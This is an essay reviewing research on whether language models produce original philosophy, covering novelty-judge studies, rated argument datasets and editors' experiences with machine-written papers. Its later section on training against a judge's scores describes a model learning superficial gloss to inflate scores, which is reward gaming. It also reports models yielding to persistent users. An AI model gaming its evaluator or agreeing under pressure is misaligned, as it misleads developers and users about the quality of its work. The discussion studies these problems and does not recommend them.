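*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 short critiques of mostly philosophical positions, 478 of them written by models. Raters scored each critique on how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, and its correctness, clarity and overall quality. The models' critiques were disproportionately weak, but the researchers had picked many of them because their best automated judges disagreed about them, so they were not typical of what models write. The raters did not see who had written a critique,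 though they could often tell. The models were also asked to criticise positions, and a critique can be very good without containing an original idea.

*From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine-assisted research, includes an older experiment in which Schwitzgebel and others compared texts from GPT-3, an early language model, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's own. Experts on Dennett tried to pick his real answer to a question out of five, and succeeded only about half the time. The result is evidence of how well GPT-3 could imitate Dennett, but not of originality, because even a perfect imitator would only repeat what Dennett already thought.

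### Asking for original metaphors

The nearest thing to the missing experiment concerns metaphors. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about each of 12 topics, including time, love and silence. They then repeated the request in five other wordings:

- one asked for a "creative" metaphor
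- one asked for an original, memorable metaphor that avoided clichés
- one asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain, with bonus points for originality
- one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery
- one told it to consider what most language models would write, and then to do something different

Each model answered each request 50 times, which makes 54,000 answers in all.

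The researchers measured variety in two ways. In one, a program converted each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and the researchers calculated how many independent directions the lists varied in. This number rose under all five wordings, and with the poet instruction it rose from about 44 to 120 for the models combined.

For the other, a language model read the answers and sorted them by their core idea. The researchers then calculated an effective number of ideas from the share p of answers that expressed each one:

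effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4, while three ideas with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent give about 1.9. The effective number averaged 3.3 with the plain request. It was 4.0 with the poet instruction and with the instruction to avoid what other models would write, but chance could easily have produced this difference. The models' wording became much more varied, but it is unclear whether they had more ideas.

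The most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 under the strongest wordings, counting only the answers that the sorting model could classify. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45. An unclassifiable answer may contain a new idea or no clear idea, and the researchers did not settle whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors. The same question would come up about philosophy, where readers can mistake obscure writing for deep thought.

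The experiment was a reply to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which argued that models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times each, and scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical in content. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company wrote identical sentences.

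Schaeffer and colleagues object that the similarity scale makes this convergence look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues' reference point is the score for answers to unrelated questions, about 0.11. But two answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, because they share a subject, length and tone. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains after the correction.

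Both groups found much repetition in the metaphors for time. A river appeared in 80 per cent of the newer answers and 90 per cent of the older ones. Human writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study measured how often people do so when asked for a metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

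If models repeat themselves in this way when they write philosophy, they can give hundreds of authors the same thesis in the same month, and it can look new to each of them. In Boden's terms, the thesis would be psychologically creative at best, and even that creativity might be the model's rather than the author's. Easwaran's pile of papers with one thesis is consistent with this, but whether machines can know things is a fashionable question, and human authors may have chosen it independently.

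### Research ideas that fared worse when tried

Computer scientists have compared new ideas from people and language models, and have followed those ideas further than anyone has in philosophy. In a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 49 specialists in language processing each wrote a research proposal, and a system built on a language model wrote others. Specialists who did not know the source of each proposal rated the system's proposals as more novel, by about 5.6 to 4.8 on a ten-point scale, and perhaps slightly less feasible. The system's ideas were repetitive, and of the 4,000 it generated on a topic, only about 200 were not duplicates.

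In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal, and other specialists reviewed the results blind. Ratings fell significantly more for the machine's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Some of what the first reviewers had taken for novelty evidently no longer seemed novel once the ideas were carried out.

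Philosophers have no experiments to run, and the closest equivalent is writing the argument out in full. In *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2026), P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at Albany, says he often starts a paper with a conclusion in mind and finds that he no longer believes it once he has spelled out the argument. Readers never see the theses he drops this way. An author who leaves the details to a model skips this test and may publish a thesis she would have abandoned if she had done the writing.

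### Why a request for originality might produce reversals

A model asked to be original may tend to take a familiar thesis and deny it. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on philosophical writing, but there are reasons to expect it to hold.

When a user asks a model for an original thesis about apology, the word "original" makes the model more likely to produce text that resembles what people have called original, bold or provocative. If Davis was right that interesting theories have the form "what seems to be X is really non-X", much of the writing people have described that way contradicts something its readers took for granted.

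The obvious view for the model to deny is the one repeated most often in its training text, that to apologise is to admit a fault and express regret. Denying it easily produces claims such as "An apology is an accusation, because it makes the injured person guilty if she does not forgive" or "An apology is a boast about one's own conscience". (Both examples are invented.) A new distinction between kinds of apology would be harder to produce, because it would have to be useful, and checking that it was new would require a good knowledge of what philosophers have published about apologies.

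Training may strengthen this tendency. Developers adjust their models towards the answers that raters prefer. A rater with only a few minutes for each answer will partly reward surprise when she means to reward originality, as a busy editor does, and the model will learn to give surprising answers. This would be a Goodhart effect, with the model in the position of an author writing for editors.

The order of writing also matters, because a model produces its text from beginning to end. Once it has written that an apology is an accusation, the most natural next step is to defend that claim. It is much less likely to conclude that the claim is false, as Magnus might. This may apply less to recent models, which often work through a problem at length before they answer and could discard a bad thesis at that stage.

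If the hypothesis is right, asking for originality should increase the share of theses that deny a familiar claim, and a model should deny the same few claims repeatedly. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to consider what most models would write and then do something else, which is close to the exercise Davis wanted to set his students. The most common metaphor became less dominant, without a clear increase in the number of different ideas. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had moved from the obvious answer to the next most obvious ones. But the experiment could not show whether models reverse familiar claims, because a metaphor does not contradict anybody's beliefs.

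Readers of machine-written prose often complain about sentences of the form "not X but Y", which are short versions of Davis's formula. These sentences are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because they need not deny anything people believe. An advertisement that calls a phone case "not an accessory but a statement", for example, denies nothing that a buyer seriously believed. Counting such sentences would measure a model's style, which can vary independently of how unusual its views are.

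### The pull towards conventional views

Some philosophers instead expect language models to be too conventional. Schulz, in *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, argues that models reproduce the average of what people have written and therefore have a built-in tendency towards conventional, conservative answers. Magnus similarly calls a model's output the algorithmic average of philosophical discourse. This description is too simple if they mean it literally, since an average of Kant and Bentham would not be a readable essay, and a user can easily get a model to write like either. It is more plausible as a prediction about what a model will write when a user asks an open question without mentioning originality. Easwaran's papers on why machines cannot know things roughly fit Schulz's account.

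Cooper and colleagues suggest that safety training could also make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which they consider an essential philosophical skill, though they do not test this. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The company wants Claude to be able to reach novel and controversial conclusions in inquiry, but to act conventionally. If Claude's moral reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude is supposed to treat this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step looks.

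Nagel gave philosophers much the same advice about knockdown arguments for unacceptable conclusions. It is easier to defend for a system that acts on its conclusions than for Nagel's readers, because a person who follows a bad argument in an essay can retract it. The advice seems more likely to affect what Claude says when a user asks for its own view than the essays it writes on request. A user who asks for a defence of the view that lying is always permissible is asking for a piece of writing, and the constitution allows that.

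The two tendencies are compatible. A model may give the standard view by default and its opposite when asked to be original, since both answers can be produced from the standard view alone. An author who wanted something further from the standard view, such as a case nobody had considered or an unnoticed ambiguity in a familiar premise, might be disappointed by both.

### Philosophy that only looks right

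It may be hard to tell whether a model has done philosophy well. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai compared this problem to image generation, at a time when image generators often drew people with six fingers. Developers could easily see that mistake, photograph more hands for training, and draw on their understanding of how hands work. In philosophy, he argued, there is little good material to train on, nobody can quickly make more, and it is hard to tell whether a model is improving. He later noted that image generators had become much better at hands, as one would expect from his explanation.

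A reader of the post replied that people would notice if their machines were bad at philosophy and would not rely on them, just as they would not use a machine that was bad at mathematics. The reader acknowledged the danger of training a model to produce philosophy that only looks good, but considered it one case of a general problem with training by human approval. Wei Dai thought it deserved separate attention, partly because people might not know how to defend themselves against bad arguments from a system optimised for persuasion.

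Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because he thinks people can usually recognise philosophy that is better than what they could write themselves. His example is Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to match. That is true, but Parfit's readers had decades of other people's criticism to help them.

An example from the dataset of Cooper and colleagues suggests that experts can agree about a short argument when they read it carefully, but that a poor argument can look very much like a good one to anyone who doesn't. The example is an argument that claims to derive a moral obligation from plain facts. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Another objects that the "ought"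 comes in with the claim that all her beliefs are true, since this implies that people have whatever obligations she thinks they have. The two critiques open with nearly the same words. Three raters gave the first an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because a report of what somebody believes about morality is not itself a moral claim. They gave the second between 0.95 and 1.

The Aunt Dahlia example also shows how easy it is to make an argument valid. If she believes that every promise is a lie, and all her beliefs are true, then every promise is a lie. If an uncle believes that some promises are honest, and all his beliefs are true, then some promises are honest. Neither argument is persuasive, but Magnus makes the stronger claim, in the Blog of the APA, that there are valid and superficially persuasive arguments for almost any philosophical position and for its negation. He does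 not defend this at length, and "almost any" would be hard to establish, but there are some famous examples. Kant set out an argument that the world had a beginning in time beside an argument that it had none, and meant both to look compelling.

If Magnus is right, an author can find a persuasive argument for almost any thesis. Before language models, finding one took more work, so authors more often did it for theses they believed. A model can write twenty arguments in the time an author once took to write a paragraph, and the author can keep the one that persuades her friends.

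### The AI Philosophy Competition and other tests

A user of the prediction market Manifold proposed a direct contest between models and published philosophy in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*. Three judges with some training in philosophy would each read summaries, less than a page long, of one idea from an AI and three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They would rank the ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI would pass if at least two judges did not rank its idea last. If the judges ranked the ideas at random, the AI would pass 84 per cent of the time. At one point traders put its chance of success at only 15 per cent, so they must have expected the judges to rank its idea last quite reliably. The planned ranking also doesn't distinguish between being surprising and being right, either of which can make an idea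 impressive.

The first AI Philosophy Competition is more ambitious. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invite each entrant to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. A model must do most of the writing, though entrants may guide it. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The judges include Easwaran and Greco, who have already rejected many papers of this kind, and David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Herman Cappelen.

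Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the panel good but skewed towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect models to do better. A strong essay in formal epistemology, which studies belief using logic and probability, would not show that models can write well about friendship or guilt. Entrants will also submit the best essays they can get. If someone generates a thousand essays and submits three, those three will show what a model can do when a person patiently selects from its work, which may be very different from what it usually writes.

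Each entrant must also explain how they produced the essays, and the organisers have set aside $5,000 for creative methods, compared with $6,000 for the three best essays. These reports could be more useful than the winning essays for learning what an instruction to be original does. They might record whether the entrant asked for a bold thesis or supplied one, how many drafts they threw away, and whether they or the model found the mistakes. But entrants will differ in their models, topics and skill, so even candid reports could not isolate the effect of a single instruction.

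A controlled comparison would give one model the same twenty topics under two instructions, identical except that one asks for originality. Researchers would collect ten arguments of about 300 words for each topic and instruction, and keep all 400, including the dull ones. A fixed length matters because the reworded requests for metaphors changed the typical length of the answers, in one case tripling it.

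Three groups of raters would then assess the arguments without knowing which instruction had produced them. Ordinary members of the intended audience would see only the thesis and rate how much it surprised them. Specialists would search the literature for the thesis and the argument. A model would be a poor substitute for the specialists at present, since *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that models' novelty scores differ substantially from experts' even when the models' stated reasons sound plausible. Other philosophers would judge how well the premises support the conclusion. The raters who worked with Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique. At ten minutes each, three ratings of strength for every argument would take 200 hours, which a modest grant could pay for.

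The hypothesis about reversals would gain support if the request for originality produced arguments that were more surprising but weaker and no more novel. Evidence against it would be a rise in novelty while strength stayed the same. A third instruction, asking for a new argument or distinction but allowing a familiar conclusion, would help explain a bad result. If the model did better with this instruction, the problem would lie partly in how it interprets the word "original", and users could avoid it by making a more specific request.

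The researchers should also give the same requests to graduate students without access to computers, because people who have an hour to say something original about apology may well reverse a common view too.

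## Can judges distinguish an original argument from a surprising claim?

Rewarding originality only works if somebody can recognise it. Specialists are slow and expensive, so computer scientists who build systems for generating research ideas often use another language model to judge which ideas are new. Several studies from 2026 compare these model judges with human experts, but they concern computer science, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison in philosophy. The closest evidence from philosophy is the rated critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected and editors' comments on the machine-written papers they receive.

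### Research questions that models overrate

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, June 2026) compares the questions behind published papers with questions that models wrote from the same background reading. Its dataset, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models identified as the ones pursued in 746 recent computer science papers. Human checkers examined 50 of these questions and confirmed that the corresponding paper addressed each one.

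Six models then read the earlier work that each question drew on and wrote five questions each. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in earlier work. The best of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 2.79 for originality and 2.08 for non-obviousness, while the authors' questions averaged 2.03 and 1.55. Both judges rated one of GPT-5.5's questions as less obvious than the authors' in 27 per cent of cases when they scored questions one at a time, and in 49 per cent when they saw the questions side by side.

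Two specialists compared 50 of the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's best alternatives, without knowing which were which, and chose the less obvious question in each pair. Their choices were very different from the models':

| Judge | Authors' question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

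The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions were framed as gaps in the literature but were narrow and too close to the background papers.

The scoring method gave the machine an advantage with the model judges, because it had five tries at each question and only the best counted. If a judge ranked all six questions at random, one of the machine's five would come first 83 per cent of the time. Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82 per cent of the 50 cases, so it may simply be unable to recognise novelty, rather than getting it backwards. The experts agreed with each other on only 60 per cent of the pairs, and they would have agreed on about half by chance, given how often each chose the authors' question. They clearly thought the authors' questions were better overall, but the study gives much weaker evidence that they could tell which individual questions were good.

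Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked the model judges directly about narrowness, meaning how closely a question was tied to a single background paper, dataset or measure. On a scale from 0 (broad) to 3 (narrow), the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17, even though only the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions was counted. Gemini's narrowness verdicts matched Expert 1's choices of the less obvious question 72 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for its verdicts on non-obviousness. For DeepSeek, the figures were 76 and 28 per cent. The improvement was much smaller for Expert 2, from 40 to 46 per cent with Gemini and from 34 to 50 per cent with DeepSeek.

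Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that model judges overlook narrowness unless asked about it. That seems right, but always choosing the authors' question would have matched the experts even more often, 78 and 56 per cent of the time. Asking about narrowness separated human questions from machine questions in this sample, but it may not help a judge choose between two human questions.

When the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the request, Gemini's questions became as broad as the authors'. The Gemini judge then lowered its average originality score for Gemini's questions from 2.39 to 1.90, and the experts still preferred the authors' questions. The judge may have been treating narrowness as a sign of novelty. This makes some sense, since a more specific question is less likely to have been asked before. But adding an arbitrary exception to the theory that knowledge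 is justified true belief would also make it new, without contributing an original idea.

### Verdicts that change with the prompt

A judge's novelty score also depends on how the researcher words the request. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested six judges in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), using ideas from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The novel ideas came from accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised.

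The researchers made a second set of ideas, meant to be less novel, by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a new idea in a given area, with one attempt and no access to the literature. They assumed that each was less novel than the highly rated human idea they paired it with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of either idea. The researchers had chosen 25 of these pairs because their strongest pairwise judge had disagreed with their labels. The professor judged the human idea more novel in all 30 pairs.

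One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel and asked which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning the reviewers. On pairs that included a machine-written idea, this difference changed GPT-5.4's verdict 55.8 per cent of the time and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 per cent. The verdicts are inconsistent whether or not the researchers' assumption holds, because two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

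When both ideas came from people, GPT-5.4 dropped only about 7 points after the same change of prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 21. GPT-5.4 was the steadier judge on human papers but not on machine-written ideas, so testing the two only on human papers would have been misleading.

More reasoning and better information did not reliably improve the judges' performance. Reducing their reasoning effort lowered performance by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with less. Giving them summaries of five related papers improved some judges by up to 16 points but made little difference to others. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the summaries turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had called a combination of two concepts novel, as the reviewers had. After seeing a paper on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination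 of existing ingredients. This mistake could be serious in philosophy, where an author's contribution is often to connect two familiar ideas.

The judges had some ability to tell whether an idea was novel. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 scored 89 out of 100 when it judged ideas one at a time and the less novel ones came from a machine, and 80 when all the ideas came from people. But these sets contain only clear cases, and most journal submissions fall somewhere in between. A judge's explanation also doesn't reliably show whether its score is right, since models in the March 2026 benchmark *Is this Idea Novel?* gave plausible reasons even for inaccurate scores.

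*Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026) gives a philosophical example of what a model can contribute. It describes testing an idea about Carl Hempel's paradox of confirmation. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second statement, so seeing one should apparently make us slightly more confident that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about the paradox accept this odd conclusion. John Q, who works on decision theory, objected that in a world with one raven and one shoe, whose colours are independent, we learn nothing about the raven from the colour of the shoe.

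He put this to OpenAI's Deep Research, which pointed him to a more complicated version of the argument that I. J. Good had published in the 1960s. It then defended the majority view vigorously but eventually agreed with him, as he says language models usually do. The reference to Good was useful because he could look it up. A claim that nobody had made the argument before would have been harder to check. If an author can usually get a model to agree by persisting, its eventual agreement is weak evidence that he was right.

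### Rating philosophical arguments

An original argument has to be worth having as well as new. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the view that people can agree about the quality of an argument more easily than about its conclusion. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is serious or misses the point.

They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

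- **Centrality** is how much of the position would collapse if the points under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the critique refutes those points.
- **Correctness** is the share of the critique's claims that are true.
- **Clarity** is how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means.
- **Dead weight** is how much of it contributes nothing.
- **Single issue** is whether it keeps to one objection.
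- **Overall** is its quality, all things considered.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If an objection half succeeds against a point on which half the position depends, it refutes a quarter of the position. A critique can also be correct but have no force, for example because it is irrelevant. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "most philosophers reject this" scores zero. The dataset tests whether a judge can recognise a good argument but not an original one, because none of the scales measures originality.

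Several raters independently assessed a random sample of 52 critiques to measure how far they agreed. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, after which few large differences remained. On a combined measure where 0 means identical ratings, the raters' first scores were between 0.08 and 0.13 from the final average, while GPT-5's were 0.17 from it. This comparison is biased toward the human raters because the average includes their own ratings. A fairer comparison uses 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated. Oesterheld's ratings were 0.14 from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.21 from them.

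One lasting disagreement among raters was over a critique that appealed to intuition. The critique was of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. Someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth are both unable to walk, so, according to the critique, it would be strange to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78. They could agree fairly well about many other critiques, but to score this one they had to decide how much an intuition should count, which is also the question that divides Moore's followers from his critics.

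The researchers also tested how well models could rank critiques of the same position, using an error measure that gives more weight to mistakes when the human ratings are further apart. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, OpenAI's o3-pro 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 0.090, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Larger and newer models generally did better, but letting a model reason for longer made little consistent difference. The paper is dated September 2025 but appeared online only in July 2026. Newer models have since replaced those it tested and may well be better judges.

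The figures also have limits that a newer model would not remove. Most critiques have ratings only from Cooper, so a model could score well by learning her opinions. The researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, and model-written ones were disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could exploit this by recognising the style without following the argument. Many positions had only one critique, or only bad ones, which leaves relatively few useful comparisons.

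### Aunt Dahlia and the stock objection

The argument about Aunt Dahlia is a good test of whether a judge has followed the reasoning. Its premises are that she believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. It concludes that he morally ought to marry Madeline. Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a moral obligation from purely factual premises, or an "ought" from an "is". But this argument is valid, and both premises look like facts about her beliefs, so it seems to derive an obligation from facts very easily.

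The experts rejected the stock objection that the first premise already contains an "ought", because that premise only reports a belief. One can accept the report without sharing the belief, as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The experts preferred the objection that the second premise introduces the moral claim.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the stock objection 0.9 out of 1, although the experts had scored it at or near zero. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the first premise is grammatically descriptive, which is nearly the reason the objection fails. It then wrote that the premise covertly introduces moral content through the belief it describes, called this a well-known fallacy, and called the objection insightful. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without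 thinking very much. Including worked examples in the prompts made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

A judge who is too fond of surprise will accept a bad argument for a startling conclusion. Opus 4 made the opposite mistake and accepted a bad objection to a startling argument. The experts say the argument does fail, so a judge that rejected it because of that objection would have been right by luck. The same judge might also reject a sound argument that resembled a familiar fallacy. A follower of Moore can say that an argument must have gone wrong somewhere without claiming to know where.

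The preferred objection is also open to dispute, though the experts gave it nearly full marks. If Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about the weather, someone who denies all moral obligations could agree that all her beliefs are true. The second premise implies an obligation only when combined with the first, and whether that makes it a moral claim is debatable. The example was also one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, so it doesn't show how often the model went wrong.

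### What editors and referees have seen

Philosophy editors have mostly described machine-written papers that were easy to reject. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen", so they sound better but the underlying argument falls short. Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, reports in an editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* at least ten submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content, in which "nothing made much sense". The authors frequently gave false university affiliations, and he suspected that someone was testing whether the journal could detect such papers.

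Referees who commented on Daily Nous also found faults they could name without knowing who wrote the paper. Graham Harman had recently reviewed an article in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. When a paper reads as if a machine helped write it, Lynette Reid, a journal editor, tells the author that "negative parallels do not constitute arguments". She seems to mean sentences of the form "not X but Y", which can sound like discoveries without giving the reader any reason to believe them.

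Some cases were harder to judge. An associate professor told the site that about 20 minutes with a submission had completely convinced them that AI wrote most of it, but the editor was less sure, so the professor had to write comments for the "author". Kenny Easwaran recognised one such paper only after a referee had commented on it. Another contributor pointed out that non-native speakers use these tools to correct their English, which can make their own work look machine-written. A referee who relies on style could easily misjudge them.

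Brian Weatherson thought that with a bit of work he could get a model to write a publishable discussion note of 1,000 to 1,500 words. He thought a full paper was further away, because models struggle to connect points thousands of words apart. If he is right, short papers with one striking claim may be the hardest for referees to judge, because they end before the author has to show that the claim fits with anything else. Philipp Stehr mentioned a political theory paper that Yascha Mounk says he generated more or less from scratch. At first glance Stehr did not think it was great, but could imagine it passing review at a low- to middle-ranking journal.

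Management research has better figures. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports on 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*. Submissions have risen by 42 per cent since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while the quality of the writing has fallen. The journal rejects most AI-heavy submissions, many before they reach referees.

Even a high rejection rate may not discourage authors. *Time for slow philosophy* describes a journal, apparently outside philosophy, that invited authors to revise and resubmit 3.2 per cent of the papers with the highest AI scores. Those papers were a third as likely as others to receive an invitation, which implies a rate of roughly 10 per cent for the rest. But if an author could generate ten such papers in the time a colleague takes to write one, and the decisions were independent, he would have a 28 per cent chance of at least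 one invitation. The problem of repeated tries therefore also arises when each try is a different paper.

The question is particularly relevant to the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, whose editors founded it to publish well-argued papers on subjects that other journals might consider too sensitive. One of them says in Delo's *Strokovna revija* that they now receive papers written largely or entirely by language models. He asks why they should reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the required standard. His question assumes that the reviewers can tell whether it does. An AI reviewer that favors the same things as the AI author would add little to the human reviewer's opinion.

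Some journals may already be using model judges unintentionally. The editors of *Organization Science* found that more than 30 per cent of their reviews involved some use of AI, and that these reviews were harder to read and paid more attention to theory and less to data. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) suggests, based on a doctoral student's experience with a well-known journal, that this also happens in philosophy, though nobody knows how common it is there.

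### Training a model on a judge's scores

A developer could train a model to be original by rewarding it for high novelty scores from a judge. None of these studies tried this, so its effects can only be inferred. But Sternlicht and colleagues note that some systems already use model judges to filter and refine their ideas, which is a milder form of the same thing.

A simple example shows why filtering is milder. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an argument's originality and its gloss, meaning whatever else impresses the judge. Suppose also that the two are unrelated, that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and that originality has a standard deviation of 1 and gloss one of 2. The expected originality of an argument with score s is then

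E(originality | s) = s × 1² / (1² + 2²) = s / 5

On average, the highest-scoring of 100 arguments will score about 5.6, with only 1.1 from originality and 4.5 from gloss. A perfect judge would pick one with an originality of about 2.5. Filtering with this poor judge is still better than choosing at random, because the judge can only choose among the arguments, not change them.

If training can add superficial appeal to a model's writing more easily than originality, the model's score can rise without its writing becoming any more original. The writing could even become less original if the features that impress the judge make arguments worse.

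The superficial features a model learns to produce would depend on the judge. The RQ-Bench results suggest that a model trained on those scores would learn to write narrow questions framed as gaps in the literature. In philosophy, it might learn to claim that everyone has overlooked a minor qualification to a familiar theory. It would learn to produce startling conclusions only if the judge scored them highly, and none of these studies tested whether judges favor them. The evidence that people overrate surprise does not show that model judges do, though a judge trained on human ratings might.

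A developer could add a second judge that rewards strong arguments. This should help if that judge recognises bad reasoning more reliably than the first recognises novelty, and GPT-5's results suggest that models have some ability to recognise bad reasoning. But a judge that often made Opus 4's mistake would reward critics for repeating stock objections and penalise authors whose arguments attract them. The model being trained might then learn to avoid startling arguments, including good ones.

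A developer could find out by asking specialists to rate the model's arguments before and after training, without telling them which were which. If the judge's scores rose and the specialists' did not, the model would have learned to get higher scores from the judge without making better arguments.

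## Should it matter who wrote a surprising claim, or whether they believe it?

Specialists can rate an argument without knowing who or what produced it, but few readers have the time or knowledge to check every premise and reference, so most rely partly on what they know about the author. If a paper claims that every promise is a lie, a reader may want to know whether the author believes it and, now that language models write philosophy, whether a person wrote it.

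### Publishing without belief

Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, argues that philosophers may publish claims they do not believe. She thinks that requiring belief would wrongly favour arrogant philosophers, who keep believing their conclusions after learning that many able colleagues reject them. A modest philosopher in that position may stop believing her conclusion, and the requirement would then prevent her from publishing it.

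Her example is Rayna, a conscientious but insecure philosopher who publishes a chapter of her dissertation because her supervisor suggests it. Critics reply, and Rayna loses what little confidence she had, but she goes on defending the argument because her new job depends on it. The argument is correct. Rayna's doubts are about herself rather than any particular premise, so readers can learn nothing about the argument from them.

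Plakias also thinks that readers don't need to know what an author believes, because a paper is supposed to contain the author's evidence. Journals hide authors' names from referees for the same reason. If a referee recommends a paper and then learns that its author has just defended the opposite view elsewhere, she should be surprised, but in Plakias's view she should not change her verdict.

This permission has limits, since Plakias accepts that "don't publish things you know to be false" is a plausible rule. In 2019 she said that even an author who hoaxes a journal makes no error as a philosopher, but she now says that hoaxers do wrong because they present a parody as research. An author could therefore publish a defence of the claim that every promise is a lie while unsure whether it is true, but not while knowing it is false and wanting only to see whether a journal will print it.

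### Advocates and their doubts

Will Fleisher, a philosopher who accepts part of this view, distinguishes two roles a published claim can play. Authors make advocacy claims to start or continue a debate, and expect readers to test them. They make evidential claims to add to what inquirers can take for granted, and expect readers to trust them. Fleisher requires authors to believe their evidential claims, but not their advocacy claims. His example of a bad author is Nelson, who writes an encyclopedia article about papers he mostly hasn't read.

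In a paper on promises, the startling thesis would be an advocacy claim, and a statement about how earlier philosophers defined lying would be an evidential one. This division seems sensible, since nobody will accept the thesis on trust, but many readers will accept the summary of earlier work. Plakias objects that one claim can be both. A specialist may treat a statement as an invitation to argue while a student takes it as established. The same problem arises when newspapers report a startling thesis, because their readers may not know that the author was only trying to start a debate.

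Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright go further and argue that scientists need not believe their published conclusions. One of their cases is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who claimed in 1907 and 1908 that gamma rays and X-rays might be, or "almost surely" were, made of matter. In private he said only that this seemed the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". Physicists now classify both as electromagnetic radiation. If Bragg's papers helped physicists find this out, they did so even though the theory was false and he had reservations about it.

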